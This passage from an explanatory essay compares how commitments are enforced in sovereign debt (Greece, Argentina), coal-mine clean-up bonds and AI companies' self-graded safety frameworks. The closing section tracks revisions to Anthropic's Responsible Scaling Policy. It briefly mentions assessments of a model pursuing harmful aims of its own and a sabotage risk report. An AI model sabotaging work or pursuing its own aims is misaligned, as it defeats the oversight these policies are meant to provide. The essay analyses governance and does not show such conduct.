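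Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe (1998) argued that a default may also damage trust in the government outside the debt market. A foreign company deciding whether to build a factory, for example, may take a default as a sign that the government would break its promises to investors as well. *R* then includes the lost factories, which a foreign bank account cannot replace. A default can also ruin domestic banks that hold a lot of their own government's bonds.

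### What defaulters have lost

Past defaults look milder than the theory suggests. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck observed that states tend to default in bad times, usually pay something, and can usually borrow again soon. They argued that lenders knowingly excuse a default when the country has visibly had bad luck, and that only an inexcusable default destroys the country's reputation. In effect, the debt has an unwritten escape clause, and the lenders judge whether it applies.

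Michael Tomz and Mark Wright (2007) compared defaults since 1820 with the state of the economy and found that only about 60 percent began when output was below trend. Bad luck explains some defaults, but many countries defaulted when output was at or above trend, and others kept paying through severe downturns.

Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), which covers three centuries of lending, found that lenders looked closely at a borrower's record. They charged new borrowers high rates, lowered those rates as the borrowers kept paying, and were more lenient toward defaulters whose circumstances offered an excuse. Tomz found little evidence that warships or trade sanctions explained repayment, which counts against Bulow and Rogoff's conclusion. Argentina kept paying its foreign debts through the 1930s while most of Latin America defaulted.

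In *Sovereign Defaults: The Price of "Haircuts"* (2013), Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch estimated lenders' losses in 180 restructurings, in which a government replaces its old debt with debt on easier terms. When lenders lost 22 percentage points more, the country's borrowing cost was about 1.5 percentage points higher in the first year afterward and still about 0.7 points higher four or five years later. Countries that imposed larger losses also stayed out of the bond markets for longer. Several earlier studies had found that borrowing costs returned to normal within a few years of a default, but most of them treated all defaults alike.

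These costs look small next to the savings. On a debt of $50 billion, an additional 22-point loss for lenders saves the government $11 billion, while an extra 1.5 points of interest on $10 billion of new borrowing costs $150 million a year. The comparison leaves out the years when the country cannot borrow at all. Governments in the worst shape may also impose the largest losses and pay the highest rates because of their poor finances, rather than paying those rates because of the losses. Still, higher interest rates alone seem unlikely to stop a government that badly wants to default.

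Cole, English and Dow examined the historical record and argue that lending to a country in default almost always resumed only after the country had partly repaid its debt. In their account, a new government that cares about its future credit settles some of its predecessor's debts to signal that it is different.

### Greece changes its own bonds

A government that has borrowed under its own law may find it easier to change that law than to simply refuse to pay. In early 2012 Greece owed private investors about €206 billion on bonds it wanted to restructure. Greek law governed €177.3 billion of this, or 86 percent, according to *The Greek Debt Restructuring* (Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati, 2013). Those bonds could be restructured only if every holder agreed, but the Greek parliament could change that requirement by passing a new law.

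On February 23, the Greek parliament passed an act that let a two-thirds majority of bondholders, weighted by the value of their bonds, bind everyone else, provided that holders of at least half the debt took part. Parliament could have legislated lower payments directly, but investors might then have claimed expropriation under the Greek constitution or European human rights law. Holders of all the Greek-law government bonds voted as a single pool, so blocking the change could have taken as much as €59 billion of bonds. Holders who ignored the offer did not count as voting against it. Greece also decided which bonds were in the pool. Just before the offer, it moved the bonds held by the European Central Bank, its largest bondholder with €42.7 billion, into a separate series that the offer did not cover.

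For every €100 of old bonds, investors received €15 in short-term notes from the eurozone's rescue fund and €31.50 in new Greek bonds, along with a nearly worthless security tied to economic growth. At market prices the package was worth about €23. Holders of 82.5 percent of the Greek-law bonds accepted by the March deadline, and the new act bound the rest to the same terms.

Greece's parliament could not change the terms of bonds issued under foreign law, mostly English law. Many of these bonds had clauses that let a majority of investors change the terms for everyone, but investors voted on each bond separately and rejected the change in 16 of them. Investors with €6.4 billion of bonds held out. Three days before the deadline, the finance minister had warned that anyone who expected to hold out and collect in full was mistaken, but Greece paid the holdouts in full, starting with a €435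 million bond in May 2012. Zettelmeyer and colleagues estimate that investors in the exchange lost 59 to 65 percent of the value of their bonds. The exchange reduced the face value of Greece's debt by about €107 billion.

The outcome for investors depended heavily on who could rewrite the contract, but foreign law does not guarantee payment. Greece's holdouts owned only 3.1 percent of the debt, and paying them was probably cheaper than a court fight in the middle of a rescue. If 86 percent of the bonds had been under English law, Greece could not have afforded to pay everyone who refused.

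Bondholders challenged the Greek restructuring in German, Austrian and European courts, in cases the legal scholar Grund covers, although Porzecanski writes that it attracted no lawsuits and only one arbitration claim, which failed. In one of these cases, Germany's highest civil court held in 2016 that Greece was immune because passing a law is a sovereign act. Bondholders had been able to sue states because courts distinguish commercial acts from public ones, but the same distinction protected a state that broke its promise by legislation.

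To win over investors, Greece had to give up some of the control it had just used. It issued the new bonds under English law and agreed to split any shortfall in its payments between the bondholders and the eurozone rescue fund, in proportion to what it owed each. This meant it could no longer default on its private lenders without also defaulting on the governments whose loans it depended on.

### What lenders pay for foreign law

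If foreign law protects lenders, they should accept a lower interest rate. Chamon, Schumacher and Trebesch (2018), in *Foreign-law bonds*, tested this with eurozone government bonds from 2006 to 2013. Because hardly any pairs of bonds differ only in their governing law, they estimated what each foreign-law bond would have yielded under domestic law. They used German bonds, which were considered free of default risk, to correct for differences in currency. The gap between the estimated and actual yields is the premium for foreign law.

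In calm times the premium was close to zero or slightly negative, so governments sometimes paid a little more to borrow under foreign law. The premium rose above 10 percentage points in Greece as default approached, and was at times well above 5 in Portugal. Across all the countries, a 10-point rise in the probability of default went with a rise of about 0.2 points in the premium, and the effect was more than twice as strong in Greece.

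The simple test predicts this, because raising *k* is worth little to a lender who thinks the government will never be tempted to default. This gives governments a poor incentive, since investors hardly reward them for giving up control early, when they would lose little by it, and reward them much more once they are in trouble. Cyprus, Greece and Portugal all returned to the bond market in 2014 with English-law bonds. Chamon and colleagues suggest that the premium may also arise because funds specializing in distressed debt prefer foreign-law bonds and bid up their prices. Those funds want the legal protection too, but they may value it more than ordinary investors do because they are prepared to sue.

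### NML Capital v. Argentina

Argentina defaulted on its foreign debt around the time the peso's one-to-one peg to the dollar collapsed. It had issued many of the bonds under a 1994 agreement, governed by New York law, in which it waived its sovereign immunity. In a *pari passu* clause, it also promised that its payment obligations on the bonds would "at all times rank at least equally" with its other foreign debt, as quoted in the National Law Review.

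In 2005 Argentina's government offered to swap the defaulted bonds for new ones worth 25 to 29 cents on the dollar, according to the law firm Cadwalader. It warned that it might never pay anyone who refused. To make the warning believable, Congress passed the "Lock Law," which barred the government from reopening the offer without legislative approval. Holders of $62.3 billion of the $81.8 billion in eligible bonds accepted, or 76 percent, compared with an average of 95 percent in other countries' bond restructurings. In late 2009 the government asked Congress to suspend the Lock Law so that it could make another offer. The government could rewrite its own commitment, so investors who had doubted the threat got a second chance. After the second exchange, in 2010, about 7 percent of creditors were still holding out, according to The Express Tribune's *Argentina pays 'vulture funds' to end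 debt saga*.

Some of the holdouts were funds that had bought the bonds cheaply in order to sue for full payment. The best known, NML Capital, a unit of the American hedge fund Elliott Management, won eleven debt-collection suits in New York but still had not collected. It persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship, but an international tribunal ordered the ship's release.

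Judge Thomas Griesa of the federal court in New York found another way to put pressure on Argentina. He ruled that Argentina was breaking its promise to treat the old bonds equally when it paid the investors who had accepted the exchange and paid NML nothing. He ordered that whenever Argentina paid some percentage of what it currently owed on the exchange bonds, it must pay NML and the other plaintiffs the same percentage of what it currently owed them. Because the default had made all of the old debt due at once, paying a single interest installment on the exchange bonds in full meant paying the plaintiffs all of the roughly $1.33 billion they were owed.

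The order had force because Argentina paid its bondholders through intermediaries. Argentina sent its interest payments to the Bank of New York Mellon, which passed them to the bonds' registered owners. The registered owners forwarded the money to clearing systems, which distributed it to investors' banks. The order directly bound only Argentina, but US court rules also forbid others to help a party violate an injunction, so the Bank of New York Mellon and the clearing systems risked liability if they passed the money on.

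In *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2013), Argentina objected that the order violated sovereign immunity law. The Second Circuit disagreed because the order did not seize anything and Argentina could pay with whatever resources it liked. Investors in the exchange bonds complained that they would suffer for a dispute between others. The court refused to let Argentina's threats to punish third parties determine the remedy, and noted that the prospectus had warned those investors about the litigation. Argentina's lawyer had already told the court that the country would not voluntarily obey.

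Before the order, Argentina could refuse to pay NML and keep paying everyone else. Afterward, it still controlled its money but not the channel through which it paid, so refusing NML meant defaulting on the exchange bonds too. In the terms of the test, the court had raised *k* without seizing any Argentine property.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal on June 16, 2014. Argentina sent $539 million to the Bank of New York Mellon for the next interest payment, but the bank did not pass it on, and when the grace period ended on July 30, Argentina was in default again. In September its Congress passed a law to replace the bank with one in Buenos Aires and to let investors swap their bonds for others under Argentine law. This would have brought the payments and the law governing the bonds back under Argentina's control. Griesa held the country in contempt, and the swap never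 took place.

Argentina had several reasons to default on tens of billions of dollars of bonds rather than pay $1.33 billion. A clause in the exchange bonds entitled their holders to any better terms Argentina voluntarily offered to others before the end of 2014, but the government still did not settle in the eleven months it remained in office after the clause expired. Many other holdouts could make the same demand. *Settling Sovereign Debt's "Trial of the Century"* (Cruces and Samples, 2016) warned that while the order stood, settling with NML would leave Argentina exposed to the next litigant. The president had also publicly promised that the "vulture funds" would not get one dollar.

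The court fight gave economists an unusual chance to measure the cost of default, because each ruling changed the odds of default for reasons largely unrelated to that day's economic news. Benjamin Hébert and Jesse Schreger (2017) found that a 10 percent increase in the probability of default lowered the value of Argentine companies' shares by about 6 percent. The damage was large, but much of it fell on shareholders, while the government decided whether to default.

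The standoff ended with a change of government, when Mauricio Macri won the presidency in November 2015 after promising to settle. On February 29, 2016, Argentina reached a $4.653 billion agreement in principle with the main holdouts (Fortune, *Argentina Has Finally Settled Its 14-Year Debt Battle*, 2016). Argentina would pay them 75 percent of what it owed and some of their legal fees (Sunlight Foundation, *Influence Abroad*, 2016). Griesa agreed to lift his order once Congress repealed the Lock Law and Argentina paid the investors who had settled. In April the government raised $16.5 billion, partly to fund the settlements, in what was then the largest emerging-market bond sale on record. The sequence fits the account in which a new government makes a partial repayment before lenders return.

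In *How Hedge Funds Held Argentina for Ransom* (Committee on Global Thought), the economists Martin Guzman and Joseph Stiglitz called the settlement terrible news for countries that face future debt crises. If holding out pays this well, fewer investors will agree to reduce a debt that a country cannot pay. The Second Circuit had considered this objection and thought such cases unlikely to recur, because Argentina was "a uniquely recalcitrant debtor" and newer bonds let a large majority of holders impose a restructuring on the rest. Since 2014 many governments have gone further and included clauses in new foreign-law bonds that allow a majority vote across several bonds at once, much like the vote Greece imposed by statute. Investors can read the clause before they buy, and the debtor cannot use it without their votes.

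### Cases since 2025

Argentina is only now settling with the last holders of the bonds on which it defaulted in 2001. Guthrie (2026), in *Duane Morris and Quinn Emanuel Secure Settlements for Holdouts*, reported in July that the fund Bainbridge Capital would get $67 million on a claim of more than $94 million. Another fund, Attestor Master Value, had agreed in principle to settle judgments of just over $450 million for an undisclosed amount. In June 2025 a New York judge had ordered Argentina to hand over shares in its state oil company, YPF, to satisfy the Bainbridge claim, and the order helped persuade the government to negotiate. Bainbridge's lawyer also suspects that President Javier Milei wants to resolve the lawsuits before borrowing abroad again. If so, both the threat of seizure and the wish for new credit gave Argentina a reason to settle, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

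Argentina has done better in a much larger case, over its 2012 seizure of YPF. In March 2026 a divided appeals court struck down a $16 billion judgment for former YPF investors. The investors have since turned to the World Bank's arbitration center, according to Law360's *Ex-YPF Investors Take Argentina To ICSID Over 2012 Seizure*. Argentina lost a dispute over securities linked to its economic growth, which it issued in its debt exchanges. Maza (2026), in *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*, reported in June that Argentina still had to deal with a final judgment against it in London.

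Venezuela tried to use its own law to block enforcement of nearly $3 billion in defaulted bonds, but in 2026 the Second Circuit ruled that Venezuelan law should not do so, according to Law360's *2nd Circuit Rejects Venezuela's Bid To Void $3B In Bonds*. Greece's parliament had been able to change bonds governed by Greek law, but a New York court does not have to let a debtor escape its obligations in the same way.

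Rich countries resist paying too. Spain has fought arbitration awards of more than $400 million in American courts. In 2026 the US Supreme Court left in place a ruling that rejected one of Spain's main defenses, that American courts had no jurisdiction over the claims. According to Law360's *Spain Cert Denial Clears A Path, But Creditors Face Hurdles*, the creditors will still face other obstacles before they collect any money.

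## Coal-mine clean-up bonds: guarantees backed by the miner's own balance sheet

A coal company lacks a sovereign's legal protection, so courts can seize its property and regulators can shut its mines. But it can still escape a promise by running out of money. This risk is especially high for the promise to restore mined land, because much of the work comes after the mine has stopped earning. According to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, the country had spent about $3.9 billion on mines that companies abandoned before 1977, and at least $10.2 billion of work on them remained.

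Congress passed the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act in 1977 to keep companies from abandoning more mines without cleaning them up. Before a company can get a permit to mine, it must file a bond, a guarantee that money for the clean-up will be available. Under *Performance bonds*, the act's section on bonds in the U.S. Code, the regulator, usually a state agency under federal supervision, must set the bond high enough to finish the clean-up if the regulator has to do it. The bond stays in force while the company mines and for at least five years of regrowth afterward, or ten in dry regions. The regulator can release up to 60 percent of the bond once the company has refilled and regraded the pit, and more once plants are established.

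The miner neither writes the rule nor judges its own compliance. The permitted forms of bond differ mainly in who holds what the miner would forfeit.

### Surety, collateral or a signature

Most companies buy a surety bond. The surety, usually an insurance company, charges the miner a yearly premium. If the miner defaults, the surety pays the regulator the amount of the bond or, with the regulator's permission, does the clean-up itself. It then has a claim against the miner for what it spent, and it may demand collateral in advance. Premiums commonly range from about one percent to several percent of the bond, depending on how likely the surety thinks a loss is. At 2 percent, a $100 million bond costs $2 million a year.

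A miner can instead hand over collateral, such as cash, government bonds, a bank's letter of credit or a first mortgage on land. The federal rules in eCFR's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* guard against many ways of losing that collateral. The regulator keeps custody of bonds and securities and counts them at market value, less a margin for legal fees and falling prices. A bank that issues a certificate of deposit as collateral must give up any right to use it to cover the miner's other debts. The regulator cashes a letter of credit if the miner has not replaced it by 30 days before it expires. Collateral is hard to escape, but it is expensive because the company cannot use cash held by the state to buy equipment.

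A self-bond is the company's own signed promise to pay. No surety stands behind it, and the company hands nothing over. Federal law leaves each state to decide whether to accept self-bonds, and only from companies that pass a financial test. The company must have operated for at least five years and meet one of these conditions:

- a credit rating of A or better on its latest bond issue;
- at least $10 million of tangible net worth, which excludes assets such as goodwill;
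- at least $20 million of plant and equipment in the United States.

A company without the rating must also owe no more than 2.5 times its net worth and have at least $1.20 of short-term assets for every dollar of short-term debt. Its self-bonds cannot exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States. GAO compared coal with hardrock mining, oil and gas, wind and solar, and found that the federal government allowed self-bonds only for coal.

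### What the state recovers

Suppose a miner has assets of $1.4 billion and debts of $1 billion, so its net worth is $400 million. Its debts are exactly 2.5 times its net worth, and a quarter of its net worth is $100 million, so a state can accept its self-bond for a $100 million clean-up if its short-term finances are also in order. The company owes $600 million of its debt to lenders with mortgages on its mines and equipment. The other $400 million, including the clean-up, is unsecured.

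Then the price of coal collapses, the company goes bankrupt, and its assets sell for half their former value, or $700 million. The mortgage lenders take $600 million. The remaining $100 million has to cover $400 million of claims, which works out to 25 cents on the dollar.

| State's recovery on a $100 million clean-up | Miner can pay but refuses | Miner bankrupt, assets sell for $700 million | Miner bankrupt, assets sell for $600 million |
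|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond, solvent surety | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cash held by the state | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Self-bond | $100 million | $25 million | $0 |

The example leaves out legal fees and assumes that the court treats the state like any other unsecured creditor, which it may not. Even so, the self-bond works only while the miner is solvent (the first column), when the state needs it least. The law already makes the miner liable for the whole clean-up, so the most a self-bond can add in that case is quicker collection. In a bankruptcy, the state must seek payment alongside the company's other creditors.

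In the simple test, the posted penalty (*P*) is $100 million in every row. With a self-bond, the escape cost (*k*) is high while the company is healthy and falls to almost nothing in bankruptcy, because the shareholders have already lost their investment. Cash held by the state still gives a struggling company a reason to finish the clean-up. The bond is set at what the state would pay someone else to do the work, and a miner with trucks already on the site can often do it for less. If it can finish for $80 million, it gets $100 million back.

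The financial test is meant to keep weak companies out, but it relies mostly on past accounts. Regulators told GAO that a subsidiary can also qualify on its own finances without disclosing those of its parent, which may later use the subsidiary's assets to pay its own debts. They also said that a state may not know how many self-bonds a company has posted elsewhere, so it cannot easily check whether the company is within the 25 percent limit.

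A company that stops passing the financial test for self-bonding has 90 days to post another kind of bond. If it doesn't, it must stop mining and start cleaning up. By then sureties may charge a high premium or refuse to cover the company, and stopping mining cuts off the income that would pay for the clean-up. Carrying out the threat could therefore hurt the regulator, just as dismissing the central bank governor could hurt New Zealand's government.

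### Alpha, Arch and Peabody

Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest American coal companies, borrowed heavily in 2011 to buy competitors, shortly before coal prices fell. They filed for bankruptcy within nine months of one another. The federal mining office put their combined self-bonds, clean-up guarantees that rested on the companies' own finances, at about $2 billion. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* counted $2.4 billion in self-bonds at all coal companies then in bankruptcy, well over half of the $3.86 billion nationwide.

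In 2015 the regulator in Wyoming, the state with the most at stake, decided that Alpha no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace its $411 million guarantee. Alpha went bankrupt without doing so. The state then agreed not to enforce the order during the reorganization, in return for a $61 million claim that would rank ahead of other creditors' if Alpha had to liquidate. It let Alpha keep mining without a valid guarantee because it thought a working mine was more likely to pay for its own clean-up than a closed one. Wyoming made similar agreements with Arch and Peabody.

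| Company | Filed for bankruptcy | Self-bonds in Wyoming | Priority claim Wyoming accepted | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | August 2015 | $411 million | $61 million | 15% |
| Arch | January 2016 | $486 million | $75 million | 15% |
| Peabody | April 2016 | $728 million | $127 million | 17% |

Wyoming ultimately did not need those claims. GAO reports that the Wyoming operator replaced its $411 million self-bond about 17 months after the order, as part of its bankruptcy settlement. By October 2017, according to the Interior Department, all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to, mostly with surety bonds. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* (2016) had described replacing at least some self-bonds as a key part of the companies' restructuring plans. Self-bonds nationwide fell to about $1.2 billion in 2017.

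This happened because the companies wanted to keep mining, which required permits, and because bankruptcy had cut their debts enough for sureties to accept them as customers. The self-bonds had little to do with it. If the mines had not been worth reopening, Wyoming would have had priority claims for about 16 percent of what the companies had promised.

Contura Energy, which had taken over Alpha's Wyoming mines, sold them to Blackjewel in 2017. Blackjewel went bankrupt in July 2019 and closed the mines overnight. Wyoming had not yet transferred the permits, so Contura and the sureties on its replacement bonds were still responsible for the clean-up. Contura later paid another company $90 million to take the mines. A company can try to escape the penalty by selling a mine to a financially weaker owner, but that did not work here because the old guarantee stayed in place until the state approved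 a new one.

### The case for self-bonds

Self-bonds are cheaper for miners than surety bonds. Replacing the $3.86 billion of self-bonds with surety bonds at a 2 percent premium would have cost miners about $77 million a year, and some sureties would also have asked for collateral. If a company is very unlikely to fail, this money buys little protection, and the company could have spent it on equipment or wages. Federal officials reasoned similarly when they wrote the financial test in 1983, because they thought some companies were sound enough that bankruptcy was unlikely.

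A spokesman for the National Mining Association also defended the industry's record, telling Courthouse News that GAO had not cited one self-bonded company that defaulted and failed to restore its land. He said a ban would make matters worse by moving more of the risk to sureties. The record is real, but its largest test ended well partly because coal companies could still reorganize. Corporate guarantees did worse at three hardrock mines in Nevada. The operator had backed part of the clean-up with $4.2 million of guarantees, which lost all their value when it went bankrupt, according to an earlier GAO finding quoted in a letter from the Idaho Conservation League (2019).

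In 2001 the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees hardrock mining on federal land, stopped accepting self-bonds because it considered them less secure than other guarantees, especially when commodity prices fluctuate. It also reasoned that a company strong enough to qualify for a self-bond should have little trouble getting another kind of bond. An environmental and landowners' group made the same point about coal in 2018, arguing that surety bonds seemed fairly cheap and that the companies still using self-bonds had good credit, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*.

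This weakens the argument from cost. A strong company saves little by self-bonding, since a surety would charge it a low premium, while a weak one would save a lot. The companies that gain most from self-bonding are therefore those whose guarantees are least reliable. A surety's premium also gives the state information that last year's accounts may not, because the surety loses its own money if it misjudges the company.

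### When the outsider fails

Sureties can go bankrupt too. A surety that had guaranteed $760,000 for four Alabama mines became insolvent, and by May 2017 the state had collected only $127,000, or 17 percent. Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond from another failed surety. These sums are small, and GAO rates the risk from surety bonds as low to moderate, compared with relatively high for self-bonds. But sureties backed 76 percent of coal guarantees in 2017, $7.8 billion of $10.2 billion, and IEEFA, an energy research group, questioned whether they could pay in a sharper downturn.

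A surety may be unable to pay in full if many miners fail together. Suppose it has $300 million in reserve and guarantees $100 million for each of twenty miners. If each miner has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are unrelated, the surety will pay out about once every two and a half years, which it can afford. If a slump in coal bankrupts eight of them at once, it owes $800 million and can pay 37.5 cents on the dollar, not much more than the self-bond paid in the earlier example. A surety that mostly insures builders and shippers would be safer, because coal prices do not bankrupt them.

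Indiana, Kentucky, Maryland, Ohio, Virginia and West Virginia run bond pools, which have a similar problem. In most of these states, a miner posts a bond that may be smaller than the cost of the clean-up and pays a fee, usually on each ton of coal, into a shared fund that covers shortfalls. When coal production falls, the fund's income falls just as failed miners leave it more land to restore. Virginia Conservation Network's *Reclaiming Coal Mines* argues that Virginia's fees are too low and have not kept up with inflation. Federal rules require a pool to have enough money for every site in default and to give miners a "substantial economic incentive" to restore their land, but do not define the phrase.

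A bond that is too small will not cover the clean-up, even if the guarantor is honest and solvent. Miners forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. Excluding the pools, the money covered the required work in 52 percent of cases and fell short in 22 percent, and regulators had not yet determined whether it was enough in the rest. Among the cases with a known result, about three in ten fell short. Some fell short because miners had dug in ways their plans did not allow, and others because miners had polluted water. The original bond usually leaves out the cost of water pollution because regulators cannot issue a permit if they expect the pollution to be long-term.

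By the time the pollution appears, the miner may not have the money for a bigger bond. Sureties also dislike open-ended obligations, and polluted water may need treatment indefinitely. Pennsylvania lets miners pay into trust funds that cover the treatment. Foundations maintain the funds and the state monitors them. This is close to escrow, since an outside holder pays for the work as it comes due, and the fund's investments can provide income for as long as the water needs treatment.

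Regulators have sometimes set bonds too low. A 2010 federal review of 23 states found that 10 had at least one mine whose bond could not be confirmed as adequate. Kentucky, for example, had left the cost of moving equipment to the site out of its bond calculations. In 2012 the federal mining office judged Kentucky's proposed fix too weak and began to revoke the state's authority over bonds, after which Kentucky raised its minimums. The state was separate from the miners, but it still took federal pressure to make it require large enough bonds.

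### The rules in 2026

In August 2016, the federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE) advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds, and the next month it announced plans to examine its bonding rules. The Trump administration withdrew the advice in 2017 and began reconsidering the plans. In 2018, GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds. According to GAO, Congress had not done so as of February 2026. The federal rules in force in July 2026 still contained the financial test, the 25 percent limit and the 90-day deadline. Some states are stricter than the federal rules. Virginia, for instance, no longer accepts new self-bonds, though old ones still cover some mines there.

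Federal supervision has become thinner. GAO's November 2026 report *Coal Mine Reclamation* found that OSMRE's staff fell from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026. The office has not published the annual report the law requires since 2020, and it does not track how long miners take to restore land after they stop producing. More than half of the country's 5,000-odd coal permits have had no production since 2000, and hundreds of sites remain unrestored. GAO's *Shuttered Coal Mines Pose Severe Risks to Health and Safety* warns that the longer a site goes unrestored, the more likely its operator is to go bankrupt before restoring it. In June 2025, OSMRE also proposed to rescind a 2024 rule on the notices it sends to states when it suspects a violation (OSMRE 2025).

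In May 2026 three members of the House introduced the *Coal Cleanup Taxpayer Protection Act of 2026*, which would ban self-bonds and require miners to replace existing ones when they renew or substantially change a permit. It would also limit how much of a state's coal bonding any one surety can provide, bar miners from pledging coal or coal mines as collateral, and make states prove that their bond pools are sound. One clause would let the Interior Department count executives' salaries and bonuses as collateral. This would put at risk some of the pay that managers can now collect for years and keep even if the company goes bankrupt before cleaning up its mines.

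## Safety rules that AI companies write and grade themselves

When Wyoming accepted a coal company's signature alone, the state still wrote the rules and could shut the mine. AI companies have made safety promises without an outside body that had those powers over them. Since 2023, twelve companies have published safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test their models for and the safeguards they will add if they find those abilities. Until 2026, no law set a fine for breaking a framework.

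Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these frameworks. It had nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the changes are public, so it is a good case for studying what happens to a promise as it becomes harder to keep.

### The promise to pause

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 described the models of the day. ASL-3 described models that could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon, and it required stronger barriers against misuse and model theft. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage.

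The prospect of a pause also gave Anthropic's staff a reason to finish the safeguards early. Seen this way, the promise was to have the safeguards ready in time, and the pause was the posted penalty (*P*) for being late. Nobody outside the company could enforce it. Anthropic would have had to stop training because of its own test results, under a rule its board could amend.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund recall that Anthropic used a footnote to reserve the right to loosen its restrictions in one case, an "extreme emergency." Its example was a "clearly bad actor" whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, so an ordinary competitor moving fast would not have qualified.

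### Revisions before 2026

Version 2.0, in October 2024, greatly widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" protections. In that event it would also press the US government to regulate. Competitive industries normally include rivals with weaker safeguards, so a company under pressure could probably have met this condition. Yet Anthropic still opened its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) by describing it as a public commitment not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

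Anthropic had at least published the grounds for departing from its promise before it needed them, but it alone would decide whether a rival's safeguards were equivalent to its own.

The change log on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) includes a review of the policy's first year, also from October 2024. The company found that it had fallen short in four ways. It had finished a round of tests three days late and had replaced some test tasks without amending the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and in one area the tests were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

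New Zealand's government did something similar when it widened its inflation band after the central bank overshot it, and loosening a target that is too tight to hit may well be justified. But anyone in New Zealand could look up the price index, whereas outsiders learned of Anthropic's lapses from Anthropic itself.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. It reduced the range of thieves that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The earlier standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and perhaps it was, but the company narrowed its own standard shortly before it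 had to meet it, which a builder cannot do to the building code.

### Version 3.0 drops the pause

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to another threshold in its policy, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims of its own. On February 10 it decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one.

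Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so the public got much of what crossing the threshold would have required. The change to the pause mattered more.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Anthropic pauses, unless a rival lacks equivalent safeguards | No duty to pause, unless Anthropic has a clear lead |
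| Security good enough to stop theft by hostile states | Promised for later thresholds | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Threshold for AI that does AI research | Replaces an entry-level researcher | Doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not follow, but now starts from looser ones, which it will tighten if rivals tighten theirs or if it is well ahead. It also made some promises that do not depend on anyone else, chiefly to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and it removed no safeguard already in place.

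Anthropic has kept a version of its promise to pause, which applies only when it has a clear lead. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It can resume when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise therefore covers the situation in which a pause would harm Anthropic least.

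The versions since February have made smaller changes. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the new research threshold and noted that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.4, from July, Anthropic also counts the research threshold as crossed if AI could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

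Management still makes most of the decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They need approval from the board and the trust only if their case depends heavily on the argument that rival models would pose the risk anyway. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information, but Anthropic's officers and governing bodies judge whether each condition is met. No one forfeits anything for breaking the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to it, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

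### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was competition. In the policy's introduction, it argues that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It repeated the point in June 2026, conceding that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange than a joint one but saying it would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

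In the same introduction, Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So the company withdrew its promise before the situation arose, without using the clause it had written for it. This was more open than waiting for a dangerous model and then invoking the clause. It was probably also easier, since nobody could point to a particular model that the promise would have stopped.

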